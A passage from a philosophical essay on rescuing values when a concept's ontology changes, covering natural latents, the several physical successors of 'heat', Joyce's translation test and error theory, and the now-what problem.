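A looser version of the theory allows concepts that contain irrelevant noise, such as the temperature of a gas combined with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Nobody can read such a concept exactly from a region of the gas. This version requires only that someone who knows one region learns nothing more about the concept from the other. Researchers can test for these noisy concepts in data more easily, but Wentworth and Lorell explain in the online version of *Natural Latents* that noise makes the guarantee of stability less satisfying.

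*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) showed that whenever there is a good noisy concept, there is also a noise-free one that is not too much worse. Lorell and Wentworth had announced a proof a year earlier, but one of its steps was invalid. The new proof, made with AI models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, shows that the total error of the best noise-free concept is at most 1,771 times that of any noisy one. Other contributors soon reduced the number to 96, and one showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

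With a factor of 96, if a noisy concept has a total error of 0.01 bits, a noise-free one is guaranteed to exist with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That bound is nearly useless for a concept with only two values, since guessing at random leaves an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the true factor is close to 2, as Lorell's tests suggest, the bound would be about 0.02 bits.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with models that contain many concepts, as most do. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains it with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters arranged in two groups. A well-organised model has a separate variable for the centre of each cluster and each group, and connects each variable only to the points it affects. If two models are both perfectly organised in the theory's sense, each concept, taken together with the broader ones above it, can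 be worked out from its counterpart in the other model. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which one shared variable explains everything the observations have in common.

In real models, concepts need not match one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, where one variable describes the tree's overall position and others describe its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, working out the shape of the whole may require information about a branch. Sometimes each concept in one model depends on a few concepts in the other. A translation map can handle this by using several new variables to work out one old one. But Eisenstat's main worked example of a near-perfect match uses sums of dice rolls, and he says less artificial examples are needed. None of this work yet shows that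 a concept such as pain or fairness meets the conditions.

### Predictive role and worth

The total that de Blanc minimises does not include the utility function U, so his program would choose the same map for an agent that wanted to reach the right end of the corridor and for one that wanted to avoid it. The conditions for a natural latent do not involve values either. Both methods match things that play similar roles in predicting observations, but those things may differ greatly in value.

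Very rarely, a patient given a muscle-paralysing drug during surgery is awake but unable to move. Suppose a surgical robot's old model had two states, "awake", in which patients move and respond, and "asleep", in which they don't. Its new model adds a third, "awake but paralysed". A patient in this third state behaves much more like a sleeping patient than like one who is awake and moving. A map based on observed behaviour would therefore translate the third state mostly as "asleep", and the robot would value it almost as highly as sleep, which the patient would regard as a terrible mistake.

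More observations might help. For example, patients may report afterwards that they were awake, and a model that included these reports would distinguish the two states better. But a method that counts only prediction errors treats the report as one more sensor reading. If the two states match on a hundred other readings, the map could still treat them as the same despite the one difference that matters.

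Researchers who study simplified models of decision problems usually guard against this by also requiring rewards to match. According to *Universal Decision Learners* (2026), ordinary bisimulation for these problems groups two states together only if they have the same immediate rewards and the same chances of leading to other groups of states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) includes equal rewards in its definition of a similar kind of map. An agent in an ontological crisis can't add this requirement to de Blanc's method, because it would need to know what the new states were worth, and it needs the map to work that out.

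The theorem about natural latents has the same limit. If one person enjoyed warm rooms and another revered caloric, and both described what they valued in terms of temperature, the theorem would give them the same function from the new physics to temperature, but only the person who enjoyed warm rooms could use it to keep valuing what she had valued before.

People also value things that fail the redundancy condition. A woman may care that her father thought of her in his last moments, though he told nobody and left no sign of it. No two separate observations reveal what he thought, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a new model of the world will represent it. The new model might represent it anyway, but she couldn't infer this from the model's success in predicting everything she would ever observe.

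## Dividing a value when the concept has several successors

When the warmth-lovers learned that heat is the random motion of particles, they still had more than one thing they could value, because physicists have several quantities that the old word "heat" could arguably refer to. These rise and fall together in most everyday situations, but someone who wanted as much heat as possible would sometimes have to choose which one to maximize.

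### How "heat" came to cover several quantities

Early students of heat did not clearly separate how hot a thing is from how much heat it contains. The chemist Joseph Black did so in the eighteenth century. Melting ice stays at the same temperature until it has all melted, although it absorbs heat the whole time. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming the resulting water to 80 °C.

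Lavoisier and others equated the quantity of heat with the quantity of caloric, a fluid they believed could not be created or destroyed. Friction was a problem for this view. In 1798 Count Rumford brought about 12 kilograms of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours by boring metal with a blunt tool. According to *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* (Callendar, 1910), the usual explanation was that friction squeezed caloric out of the metal. But the tool had ground off only about 270 grams of powder, and Rumford argued that so little metal could not have supplied so much heat. By the 1850s James Joule and Rudolf Clausius had replaced caloric with energy. On their account, friction turns work into heat, and an engine turns some heat back into work.

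Modern physicists distinguish at least four things:

- *Temperature* determines which way heat flows when two bodies touch.
- *Internal energy* is the energy of a body's particles, including energy due to the forces between them.
- *Heat*, in the textbook sense, is energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one.
- *Entropy* is a measure of how many arrangements of its particles a body could have while looking the same from outside. When a little heat flows into a body without any waste, its entropy rises by the energy received divided by its absolute temperature.

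In textbooks, "heat" means only energy in transfer, so no body contains any heat, as Fuchs, D'Anna and Corni (2022) point out in *Entropy and the Experience of Heat*. This makes the textbook sense an odd successor for someone who valued heat. If she valued heat in this sense, she would have reason to keep the windows open while heating her house in winter, because more energy would then flow out of the house, even though the rooms would be colder.

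Temperature is a better candidate, but it isn't simply the motion of molecules. The bridge law that links temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules holds for a gas that classical mechanics describes well, but it can fail badly elsewhere. In a piece of copper, for example, quantum mechanics prevents the free electrons from all settling into the state of lowest energy, so even near absolute zero they have as much kinetic energy on average as the molecules of a gas at more than 30,000 °C. The radiation inside an empty oven also has a temperature, although radiation contains no molecules.

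Physicists therefore use a more general definition,

1/T = dS/dE

which says that a body is cold if a little extra energy E raises its entropy S a lot, and hot if the same energy raises it only slightly. The bridge law follows from this definition in the special case of the classical gas. Norsen (2010) argues that "temperature" remained the same concept through two radical changes of theory, even as physicists found new ways to define it. Someone who had valued temperature could therefore keep her value throughout. Someone who had too quickly rescued warmth as kinetic energy would have to be impressed by the electrons in a frozen copper pan.

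### Caloric as entropy

In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. Caloric does work by falling from a high temperature to a low one, he thought, and all of it arrives at the bottom. Joule and Clausius seemed to have refuted this, since an engine passes less energy to its condenser than it takes from its boiler. Callendar replied that Carnot had been right about a different quantity. With suitable units, his result for an ideal engine is

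W = Q(T₁ − T₂)

where W is the work done, Q is the caloric, and T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of boiler and condenser.

Suppose such an engine takes 400 joules from a boiler at 400 kelvin, does 100 joules of work, and passes the other 300 to a condenser at 300 kelvin. The condenser receives a quarter less energy than the boiler supplied, but energy divided by temperature is 1 joule per kelvin at both ends. Carnot's caloric behaves like energy divided by temperature, the quantity Clausius named entropy in 1865. Callendar concluded that "entropy was merely caloric under another name".

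The match fails when no engine is involved. If the 400 joules leaked from the boiler to the condenser, the boiler would lose 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the condenser would gain 1.33. Carnot's measure of caloric therefore increases whenever heat flows directly from hot to cold, as Callendar acknowledged, so entropy can be created even though it can't be destroyed.

Lunn (1919), in *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle*, argued that "quantity of heat" had been a single vague concept that split into energy and entropy. In Black's experiments, where heat flows directly between bodies, energy stays constant and entropy grows. In Carnot's ideal engine, entropy stays constant and thermal energy falls. Lunn thought Carnot's only important error was to use figures for energy where his theory needed figures for entropy.

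Lunn compared this with the "amount of gas" in a balloon rising through water. If the balloon is sealed, the mass of gas stays the same while the volume grows. If gas escapes at the right rate, the volume stays the same while the mass falls. Someone who had only said "amount" would have to decide whether she meant mass or volume. Lunn found it hard to see how either energy or entropy could simply be the true measure of heat.

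Fuchs and colleagues think that entropy is closer than energy to the everyday idea of an amount of heat. A rechargeable battery gets warm when it runs an appliance and again when it is recharged. Recharging reverses the chemical reactions but doesn't take back the heat. In ordinary speech, heat is something that fires and friction make and that can drift away but never vanish. This description fits entropy better than energy, which nobody can make. But entropy also increases when two different gases at the same temperature mix, and people wouldn't ordinarily say that the mixing made heat.

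### Whether the fluid mattered

The caloric theory is on Laudan's list of successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing, so realists have tried to show that its successful parts survived. In a 1994 article, Psillos argued that three of the theory's achievements never depended on heat being a substance: the laws of calorimetry, the theory of gases that expand or contract without exchanging heat, and Carnot's account of engines. Thermodynamics can account for all three.

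The speed of sound is a good test. Newton's calculation assumed that squeezing air by 1 per cent raises its pressure by 1 per cent, but the observed speed required a rise of 1.41 per cent. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained that sound compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms and its pressure rises more. Laplace believed in caloric, but Callendar observed that Laplace's main result, which links the 1.41 figure to two specific heats of air, follows from definitions whatever heat is, and this supports Psillos.

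Chang (2003) disagrees in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*. He argues that beliefs about caloric as a material, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes, and that a belief's survival would not show it was true. The theory's explanation of why things expand when heated illustrates his first point. Particles of caloric were supposed to repel one another and push matter apart, and nothing remains of that explanation without a repelling fluid.

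Votsis and Schurz (2012) take a middle position in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*. They think their comparison of the caloric and kinetic theories supports the view that science reveals only the structure of the unobservable world, roughly how things are related rather than what they are. Cañas (2025) argues in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* that historians' ordinary standards can settle the continuing dispute, by testing how well each side reports what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material.

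Someone rescuing a value doesn't have to wait for the answer, because all sides agree that there is no heat fluid. If she valued some other feature of heat, she needs to know whether that feature survived, and the feature may have had no part in the theory's successes.

She should also be careful about relying on terminology to trace a concept's successors. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a term can hide continuity between theories and that keeping one can hide a radical change. Physicists stopped saying "caloric", although much of what Carnot said about it is true of entropy. They kept saying "heat" but stopped using it for something a body contains.

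### Two buckets of water

Suppose a woman who values heat for its own sake can keep one of two buckets. One holds 1 kilogram of water at 80 °C and the other holds 4 kilograms at 20 °C. To compare them, we can start from water at 0 °C and assume that every kilogram takes 4.186 kilojoules to warm by one degree. The energy added to a mass m is then 4.186 × m × (temperature in °C), which is about 335 kilojoules for either bucket. The entropy added is

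S = 4.186 × m × ln(T/273.15)

where T is the final temperature in kelvin. This gives about 1.08 kilojoules per kelvin for the hot bucket and 1.18 for the cool one. The cool bucket has more because a joule adds more entropy to cold water than to hot.

Two other quantities matter to people who use hot water: the energy each bucket would give to a room at 20 °C, and the most work an ideal engine could get from each bucket by cooling it to surroundings at 0 °C.

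| Successor to "heat" | 1 kg at 80 °C | 4 kg at 20 °C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 80 °C | 20 °C | Hot bucket |
| Internal energy above 0 °C | 335 kJ | 335 kJ | Neither |
| Entropy above 0 °C | 1.08 kJ/K | 1.18 kJ/K | Cool bucket |
| Energy passed to a room at 20 °C | 251 kJ | 0 kJ | Hot bucket |
| Greatest possible work | 41 kJ | 12 kJ | Hot bucket |

If she owned both buckets, whether she should pour them together would also depend on which successor she valued. Mixing them would give her 5 kilograms of water at 32 °C, with the same total energy and about 0.06 kilojoules per kelvin more entropy. She could instead run an ideal engine between the buckets until their temperatures were equal. That would yield about 18 kilojoules of work and leave the water at 31 °C, with the same entropy but less energy. If she valued entropy, she should mix the water, and if she valued energy,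 she should at least not run the engine. If she valued having something very hot, she should do neither.

### Ways to divide the value

She could give the whole value to one successor. This leaves her with a single clear goal, and she loses little if the successors rarely disagree. It is harder to defend when two successors fit her old beliefs about equally well and disagree about something important, because she then drops half of what she may have valued over a slight difference in fit.

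Giving some weight to each successor avoids this, but she then has to add degrees to kilojoules. One method is to score each bucket by its share of the pair's total. In Celsius, the hot bucket has 80 of the 100 degrees, so it scores 0.80 for temperature, and it scores 0.476 for entropy. If entropy counts three times as much as temperature, the hot bucket's overall score is 0.56 and it ranks first. But if she measures temperature in kelvin, its temperature score falls to 0.546 and its overall score to 0.49, so the cool bucket ranks higher. Kelvin has the less arbitrary zero, but on that scale water at 80 °C is only 20 per cent hotter than water at 20 °C, which hardly matches how the two feel to a bather. Weights make sense only after she has decided how much of one thing she would give up for another, which she can't learn from the physics.

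A third option is to choose the successor by context. She could go by temperature when she runs a bath, by the energy passed to the room when she fills a hot-water bottle, and by work when she builds an engine. People already treat "size" this way, using height for a doorway and weight for a lift. The method is consistent as long as the contexts really differ in what she needs. If a change of wording alone could switch her from temperature to entropy, she might pay to exchange the cool bucket for the hot one and then pay again to change back. The method also doesn't help the original warmth-lovers, who wanted the world to be warm for its own sake and not for any particular use.

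The remaining option is to ask which feature she prized. If she loved sinking into a hot bath, she valued temperature. If she liked knowing that the house would stay warm until morning, she valued energy that would pass into the room. Few people can have valued a fire for producing entropy, even though there is a strong case that entropy is what Carnot called caloric.

She should ask this last question first, because the answer often makes the other methods unnecessary. If she finds that she prized different features on different occasions, she can divide the value between them by context. She needs weights only if she wants two features for their own sake and has to trade one against the other. If she finds no preference, she may as well pick one successor, since she has no reason to think she is losing anything by it.

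### Chili peppers and fireplaces

A concept can also have several successors because people used it for different things. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a community that had treated the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth. A chili feels hot because the capsaicin in it acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to scalding temperatures, but the chili doesn't warm a thermometer.

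According to Yudkowsky, the community might by default conclude that there are two physical kinds of valuable warm thing and that each inherits the old value. Or the discovery might change how people feel about one or both kinds, making it less obvious what should inherit the value. He doesn't say how to choose between these outcomes.

Whether to divide the value also depends on what people in the community valued about warmth. Those who wanted the outside world to be warm have learned that chilies never contributed to that, so they have a reason to stop counting chilies as a source of warmth, though they may still enjoy the taste. People who valued the sensation could keep a single value attached to the feeling, since chilies and fires turn out to produce it partly through the same receptor.

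If the community keeps both kinds, dividing the value is easier than it was with the buckets. Every bucket of water has a temperature, an energy and an entropy, so its owner needs a rule for combining them. A chili and a fire are separate objects, so each can keep the value it had. The community already knew how many chilies it would give for an evening by the fire, and the facts about nerve receptors don't require it to change that number.

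The divided value will still fail to cover some new cases. A capsaicin cream for sore muscles feels hot, but it is neither food nor a source of heat. A community that had rescued only "hot food" and "hot objects" would not count the cream as either, although anyone who valued the sensation would want some.

### How a hidden split shows itself

A cook who heats a pot of water raises its temperature, energy and entropy together, so she can use the word "heat" all her life without learning that the concept has several successors. Lunn explains that energy and entropy are especially easy to confuse because they are proportional to each other at any one temperature, so the difference shows only when someone compares heat at different temperatures. Similarly, people did not distinguish the two successors of Newton's concept of mass because nobody had weighed anything moving at close to the speed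 of light.

Rival theories can go unnoticed in the same way. According to lecture notes from NYU, nineteenth-century physicists could derive the heat conduction equation whether they took heat to be matter or motion. Practical people had little reason to change their vocabulary. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* reports that British engineers such as Robert Stephenson and Isambard Kingdom Brunel were still talking about caloric in the 1850s.

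A split becomes visible when one successor changes and another doesn't:

| Process | Temperature | Internal energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming a pot of water | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Melting ice at 0 °C | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Compressing insulated air without friction | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Letting an ideal gas expand into an empty, insulated container | Same | Same | Rises |

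We can't tell from the cook's past choices which successor she valued, because if she always preferred the hotter of two equal pots, she always chose the one with more of all three. Even someone who knew every choice she had ever made couldn't predict which bucket she would take. She might not be able to predict it either, since she had never needed an opinion about which successor mattered.

A person whose valued concept has several successors can check whether they split before it matters, by asking whether anything could raise one successor in each pair without changing the other. This is useful even when the concept has an excellent successor. The temperature of a gas is the standard example of a concept that carries over safely between models, but a person who had valued the gas's energy would want something other than temperature.

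The split matters more the harder someone pursues the value. A person who only wants a comfortable room may never have to choose. But suppose someone else has 335 kilojoules of energy and wants to get as much heat from it as she can. If heat is entropy, she should spread the energy thinly. Putting it into 80 kilograms of water at 0 °C would raise the temperature by only one degree but add 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy, more than in either bucket. If heat is temperature, she should put all the energy into the smallest speck of matter she can find.

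## What to do when no successor is good enough

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if none is good enough. When people stopped believing in witches, the closest candidates were ordinary women whose neighbours had fallen ill, and there was no reason to feel about these women as people had felt about witches. Someone trying to rescue a value therefore needs a way to tell when even the best candidate is too far from what she valued.

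### Joyce's translation test

Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, proposes a test based on translation. Suppose we have mostly worked out the language of a people who explain burning by "schmogiston", much as European chemists once explained it by phlogiston, but who deny something the chemists firmly believed about it. If that denial alone would stop us from translating "schmogiston" as "phlogiston", the belief is a *non-negotiable commitment* of the concept, meaning that nothing counts as phlogiston unless the belief is true of it. A concept is empty if enough of its non-negotiable commitments are false.

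A commitment can be looser than a single belief. Joyce imagines that the chemists held three beliefs: that bodies store phlogiston, that burning releases it, and that soot is almost entirely made of it. We might accept the translation if the speakers denied any two of these beliefs, but not if they denied all three. The concept would require only that at least one be true. This leaves room for near-realizers, and Joyce thinks it gives the same result as Lewis's method.

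A real example is the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness that European explorers met in the South Pacific. If the islanders had disagreed with the Europeans only about which acts were forbidden, "morally forbidden" would have been a fair translation. But tapu involved a pollution that could reside in objects, spread by touch and come off with ritual washing. Joyce concludes that nothing is tapu, because there is no such pollution. The islanders' agreement about which things were tapu doesn't show that anything was, just as chemists' agreement that phlogiston was escaping from a flame didn't show that phlogiston existed.

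Some concepts survive large errors. For most of history people thought motion was absolute, so that a thing was either moving or at rest regardless of what it was compared with. Physicists gave up this belief without concluding that nothing moves. As Finlay reports, Joyce explains why the concept of motion survived and that of a witch did not by what people used each one for. People used "motion" to talk about objects changing position over time, which objects do, whereas they used "witch" to talk about women with supernatural powers, who do not exist.

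Finlay leaves the case of simultaneity open. Suppose a people had always held that two events are simultaneous only relative to an observer's motion. We would probably still translate their word as "simultaneous", since they would use it to arrange meetings and judge races as we do. The concept would then survive Einstein's theory. But that would not help the friends who wanted their toasts to share one moment for the whole universe, because a concept can pass Joyce's test and still lack the feature that someone valued.

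The test also depends on guesses about which translations we would accept in situations that have never arisen, and Joyce does not offer it as a widely usable procedure. We can't infer that a belief was negotiable just because it turned out to be false. Joyce discusses the belief that anyone who judges an act to be obligatory has at least some motivation to do it. He thinks this is false because some people do wrong for its own sake, like the narrator of an Edgar Allan Poe story who injures an animal because he knows he shouldn't. A critic might reply that morality was therefore never committed to the belief, but Joyce objects that this begs the question against anyone who thinks morality rests on a mistake. The same reasoning would let us keep the concept of a witch by claiming that, since nobody has supernatural powers, "witch" must never have implied them.

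### Applying the test to morality

Joyce doubts that morality depends on that belief about motivation. His main argument is about authority and starts from Mackie's view that moral claims presuppose an authority that nothing has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie accepted that rules can apply to people regardless of what they want, as the rules of chess do. He objected only to demands supposed to hold independently of every human institution.

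In *Metaethical Revisionism*, Prinzing recounts Joyce's example of Celadus, a man whom kidnappers force to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, but doing so is his only hope of survival. The rules apply to him, yet he has no real reason to obey them. Most people think moral rules, by contrast, bind a person whether or not he accepts them. Joyce thinks this belief is non-negotiable and false, so he concludes that nothing is morally wrong. This is an *error theory* of morality, the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state truths but systematically fail.

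Finlay replies with the example of an ancient sailor who sees one ship at anchor and another drifting. The sailor says the second ship has moved and the first has not. He is right, even if he would insist that motion is absolute, because he judges motion by comparing positions. Finlay thinks people likewise judge acts by standards and ends, whatever theory of morality they hold. They can also imagine that a villain has no reason to stop, yet still call his crimes wrong.

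This defence doesn't work for witches. People treated a wart or a sick neighbour only as evidence of witchcraft, and they could imagine an innocent woman with every outward sign. It is less clear whether people treat violating a standard as wrongness itself or as a sign of something with more authority, and people may differ on this.

Prinzing argues that error theorists have neglected the premise that the faulty belief is non-negotiable, and that this premise is almost certainly false. People have revised their concepts of mass, atoms, marriage and race without concluding that these things don't exist. Prinzing agrees that revision has limits. Someone could deny that God spoke to Moses on Mount Sinai and still be talking about God, but probably not if she denied that God created the universe. Like some defenders of conceptual engineering, he sets the limit by asking whether the revised concept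 serves the old one's function.

In later work, Joyce also asks whether a way of talking could keep its role without the false belief. He thinks moral talk could not, while Finlay thinks it could. So they largely agree on this test but disagree about what moral talk does for people.

Ordinary concepts have no sharp list of commitments, and Joyce accepts that it is vague how much each commitment matters. This vagueness is harmless for witches, since nothing counts as a witch on any reasonable list, but it makes a confident verdict about morality hard to defend. The verdict also may not need to be all or nothing. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, point out that a way of thinking and talking might contain an error in many ways, and that the standard error theory describes only one. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, argues that Mackie himself did not reject all substantive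 moral claims, but wanted to remove the faulty ones and keep those that were already free of error.

A person rescuing a value can ask whether the nearest candidate lacks any feature without which she wouldn't want the old thing at all. If it does, the candidate is too different for her, even if it is similar enough for a translator to use the old word for it.

### Five answers to the now-what problem

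Suppose Joyce is right, and a woman who has always thought that stealing is wrong comes to agree with him. Philosophers call the question of what she should do next the "now-what problem". François Jaquet's *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* distinguishes five answers.

She could stop making moral judgements, as people stopped making judgements about witches. She would no longer believe anything false about morality, and she might be happier. Elliott and Isserow mention the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who blamed moral belief for guilt complexes and competition between egos. She could still pity people who lose their savings to a thief, because pity doesn't require a belief about wrongness. But if she finds a wallet that belongs to someone she dislikes, she may feel no pity for him, and the thought that keeping it would be wrong might have been her only motive to return it.

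A second possibility is for her to go on judging in daily life that stealing is wrong, and to disbelieve it only in philosophical discussions. If she could manage this, she would keep her motive to return the wallet. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane argues that nobody can genuinely believe that nothing matters while believing that pain is bad. Similarly, anyone who believes there are no witches must believe that Sarah Good, who was hanged at Salem, was not one. This is too strict as a claim about psychology, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs. Elliott and Isserow object, more practically, that the disbelief will sometimes come to mind outside philosophical discussions. This is especially likely when she is deciding whether a moral duty is worth the trouble, which is when she most needs the moral belief.

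Joyce recommends treating morality as a useful fiction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his position as the claim that people may sensibly keep using moral language after recognising that it is fundamentally flawed. The woman would say "Stealing is wrong" much as a storyteller says that Sherlock Holmes lives in London, without lying or being mistaken. Make-believe can also stir real feelings, as frightening films do. But Elliott and Isserow point out that pretending a rock is a spider is less frightening than believing there is a spider in the bedroom. Joyce also observes that storytellers drop the pretence when someone seriously asks whether they believe it, and a person tempted to keep a wallet may well ask herself that question.

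Finlay finds a tension in Joyce's proposal, because if moral talk is worth keeping for a use it always had, then referring to absolute authority was never its whole point. Joyce can answer that the truth of speakers' claims depends only on what they mean to refer to. Talk of witches may also have served to protect villagers' health, punish sinners and keep women from gaining power, but that didn't make it true. So Finlay's objection doesn't refute the error theory by itself. It can still help someone rescue a value, because what she cared about may be among the concept's other uses. For example, a villager who mainly wanted to keep her neighbours healthy can still want that after she stops believing in witches.

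Matt Lutz and several other philosophers would have the woman substitute a new concept, replacing her belief that stealing is wrong with a belief about something that exists, such as the harm theft does to people. This is close to value rescue, except that she admits the new concept is not the old one. She can defend the new belief with evidence and use it in arguments. But a thief can agree that theft harms people and not care, so the substitute lacks the authority that made the old concept attractive. The choice of substitute also matters, because two concepts can guide action equally well and still favour different acts, as "ought" and "ought\*" do in Eklund's 2026 paper.

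The remaining answer is to change what moral sentences express. Ridge and Sebastian Köhler have proposed that error theorists could reform moral language so that "Stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval rather than a belief. Disapproval doesn't require any special authority in the universe. Some of Joyce's arguments against the view that people already speak this way also count against the reform. He imagines a hospital ethics committee whose members deliver their judgements as cheers and grunts. He also notes that "Boo to stealing" makes no sense after the word "if", yet people constantly reason from sentences such as "If stealing is wrong, then helping a thief is wrong". Reformers would need to explain how such reasoning still works. And if moral talk influences people because it seems to give them a reason they can't escape, it may influence them less once everyone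 knows that it only expresses attitudes.

Jaquet argues that the last two answers are versions of the first, because in both cases the woman gives up her moral judgements. An abolitionist can also dislike theft and believe that it does harm. Defenders of substitution reply that if she goes on using the word "wrong" for her new belief, she does something an abolitionist cannot. This dispute matters more for classifying theories than for rescuing a value. Under all five answers, she can go on caring about the victims of theft if she cares about them for their own sake. But if she cared only about obeying an authority that no one could escape, she cannot recover that value under any of them.

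### Valuing something that does not exist

She could also leave her value as it was. In an online debate about whether values survive a change of ontology, one participant described a child who comes home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, and learns that she was too busy. He still values cake, and has only learned that his evening will contain less of what he values than he expected. The participant thought that a person who loses belief in God could likewise keep her value and conclude that the world is worse than she had supposed.

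This is an honest response to a loss, and it doesn't require a forced substitute. But another participant objected that the child doesn't think the cake makes other things good, whereas many believers think God does. The comparison works for things that people simply want, and less well for things that were supposed to give everything else its value.

When a value concerns something that doesn't exist, its practical effect depends on whether the agent wanted more of that thing or less. Someone who wants to find a sister she never had will always be disappointed, but someone who wants a village without witches already has one.

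Pärnpuu calls goals that rest on a false connection "warrantless", and imagines a medieval inventor who builds a machine to end disease by killing witches. The machine measures its success by how much disease there is, and eventually finds that the killing makes no difference. Pärnpuu points out that nothing connects "Witches cause disease" to "Bacteria cause disease" in the way a bridge law connects temperature to the motion of molecules. But if the machine's real goal was to end disease, it doesn't need such a connection, and can stop killing witches and look for the true cause.

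If the machine's final goal was killing witches, it would be safest for the machine to keep that goal unchanged and understand that there are no witches, because it would then have nobody to kill. A machine that rescued the goal by finding the nearest thing to a witch would be much more dangerous.

The child could also bake a cake himself. People can sometimes create what they thought already existed. For example, someone who had hoped the wicked would face justice after death can work for better courts. The new thing may lack some of what made the old one valuable. The child might have wanted a cake his mother had made for him, and one he bakes the next day won't be the cake he expected that evening.

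Some missing things cannot be created. No engineer can build a clock that gives one time for every observer in the universe. Nobody can create the moral authority Mackie described either, though for a different reason. People can invent institutions with rules, as they invented chess and promising. But this authority was supposed to hold independently of all institutions, so nothing people set up could have it.

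### An agent with no other value

The child can enjoy other things that evening. Participants in the same debate considered a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that no being in its universe can have any. The participant who had described the cake accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot. Its utility function would assign zero to every state it could reach, so it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. It might shut down or do anything else.

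Its indifference would also be fragile. Suppose the robot thinks there is one chance in a million that the discovery is mistaken, and that if it is, a search would lead to experiences worth 100. The search then has an expected value of 0.0001 and everything else has none, so the robot should spend all its resources on searching. A second value could prevent this. If the robot also valued tidy rooms at 0.001 each, it would do better to clean one than to search.

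Humans rarely have only one value, though some have thought they had none. Kahane retells a story by the philosopher R.M. Hare about a young Swiss student staying with him who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare explained that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and got the student to admit that he was concerned about many things. By Hare's account, that ended the crisis.

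Kahane thinks Hare may have been wrong about the word "matters". If it means "matters objectively", and nothing does, then the student was right that nothing matters, whatever he was concerned about. His concerns could still have guided his choices. As Kahane notes, having no reason to care about anything doesn't give someone a reason to be indifferent. For example, a nihilist who enjoys music makes no mistake by listening to it.

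Losing only morality would be a smaller loss, because a person could still have reasons to look after her own interests. But Kahane thinks people who fully came to believe that nothing matters would be very unlikely to go on as before. If he is right, the student's concerns might have faded if he had kept believing his conclusion. The same could happen to everyone if, as Dai worries, no translation of human values would be acceptable.

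In the online debate, one participant suggested that a person in this position would keep functioning and gradually build new aims out of the old ones. Another thought that the old agent would in effect have died and a different one would have taken over the same body.

### Whether to find out

If a person can lose so much by discovering that a concept is empty, they might do better not to investigate. Elliott and Isserow argue that most people would probably do better not to investigate moral nihilism. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She is 90 per cent confident that some acts really are right or wrong. An infallible oracle offers to tell her for free whether moral nihilism is true.

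They argue that she should refuse, on three assumptions:

1. Alice would usually want to do what she believes is right even if nihilism were true, because she also cares about her friends and her reputation.
2. She gets a pleasant feeling, or some similar benefit, from believing that she has done the right thing, and she would lose it if she came to believe nihilism.
3. Nothing she would gain by learning that nihilism is true would make up for this loss.

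Suppose, for illustration, that helping Bob is worth 10 to Alice if it is really right and 5 if nothing is right, that not helping is worth 0, and that she gets 1 more whenever she believes she has done the right thing. If she refuses the oracle's offer, she will help, and the expected value is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.5. If she accepts, she will help whatever she hears, but she will lose the extra 1 if nihilism is true, so the expected value is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.4. Accepting is worse because the oracle's answer can't improve her decision but might spoil her pleasure in it.

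The result could change if Alice would also enjoy becoming certain that morality is real. If she is already 90 per cent confident, the argument works only if the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. Elliott and Isserow expect the gain to be tiny for someone that confident. Their 90 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on discussions with philosophy students.

Elliott and Isserow's evidence for the second assumption is indirect. Most people consider themselves morally above average, and they overrate their morality more than their intelligence. Elliott and Isserow take this as a sign that people prize being good, not just being helpful, since helpfulness is as easy to check as intelligence. They also cite an experiment in which children heard fairy tales with different endings. Four-year-olds enjoyed the story more when the villain's punishment was harsher, while eight-year-olds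 preferred a punishment that fitted the crime. This suggests that moral judgements affect how much people enjoy a story, but it is little evidence of how people feel after helping someone move a sofa. Elliott and Isserow knew of no study that had tested the effects of believing in nihilism.

They accept that some people should take the oracle's offer. Philosophers may enjoy the question enough to make the risk worthwhile. People who suffer from scrupulosity, a disorder of constant, excessive moral anxiety, might be relieved to hear that nothing is morally wrong. So might a parent who believes she ought to give most of her money to strangers and feels guilty about spending it on her children.

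The loss would also be smaller if Alice could find a good successor to "right". She might then take pleasure in having done what she would want on full reflection, even after the oracle told her that nothing was right in the old sense. Elliott and Isserow consider a similar reply on behalf of moral fictions, and think a fiction would reduce the loss without removing it. A successor she sincerely believed in might reduce it further, since she wouldn't have to pretend.

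Their argument considers only the harm to the person who learns the truth, and they decline to extend it to other subjects. Extending it to witchcraft would clearly be wrong. A judge who had sentenced people to death as witches might have slept better if he had never learned that witches don't exist, but his ignorance would have endangered the next woman accused in his court.

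## Free will and moral responsibility as a full case

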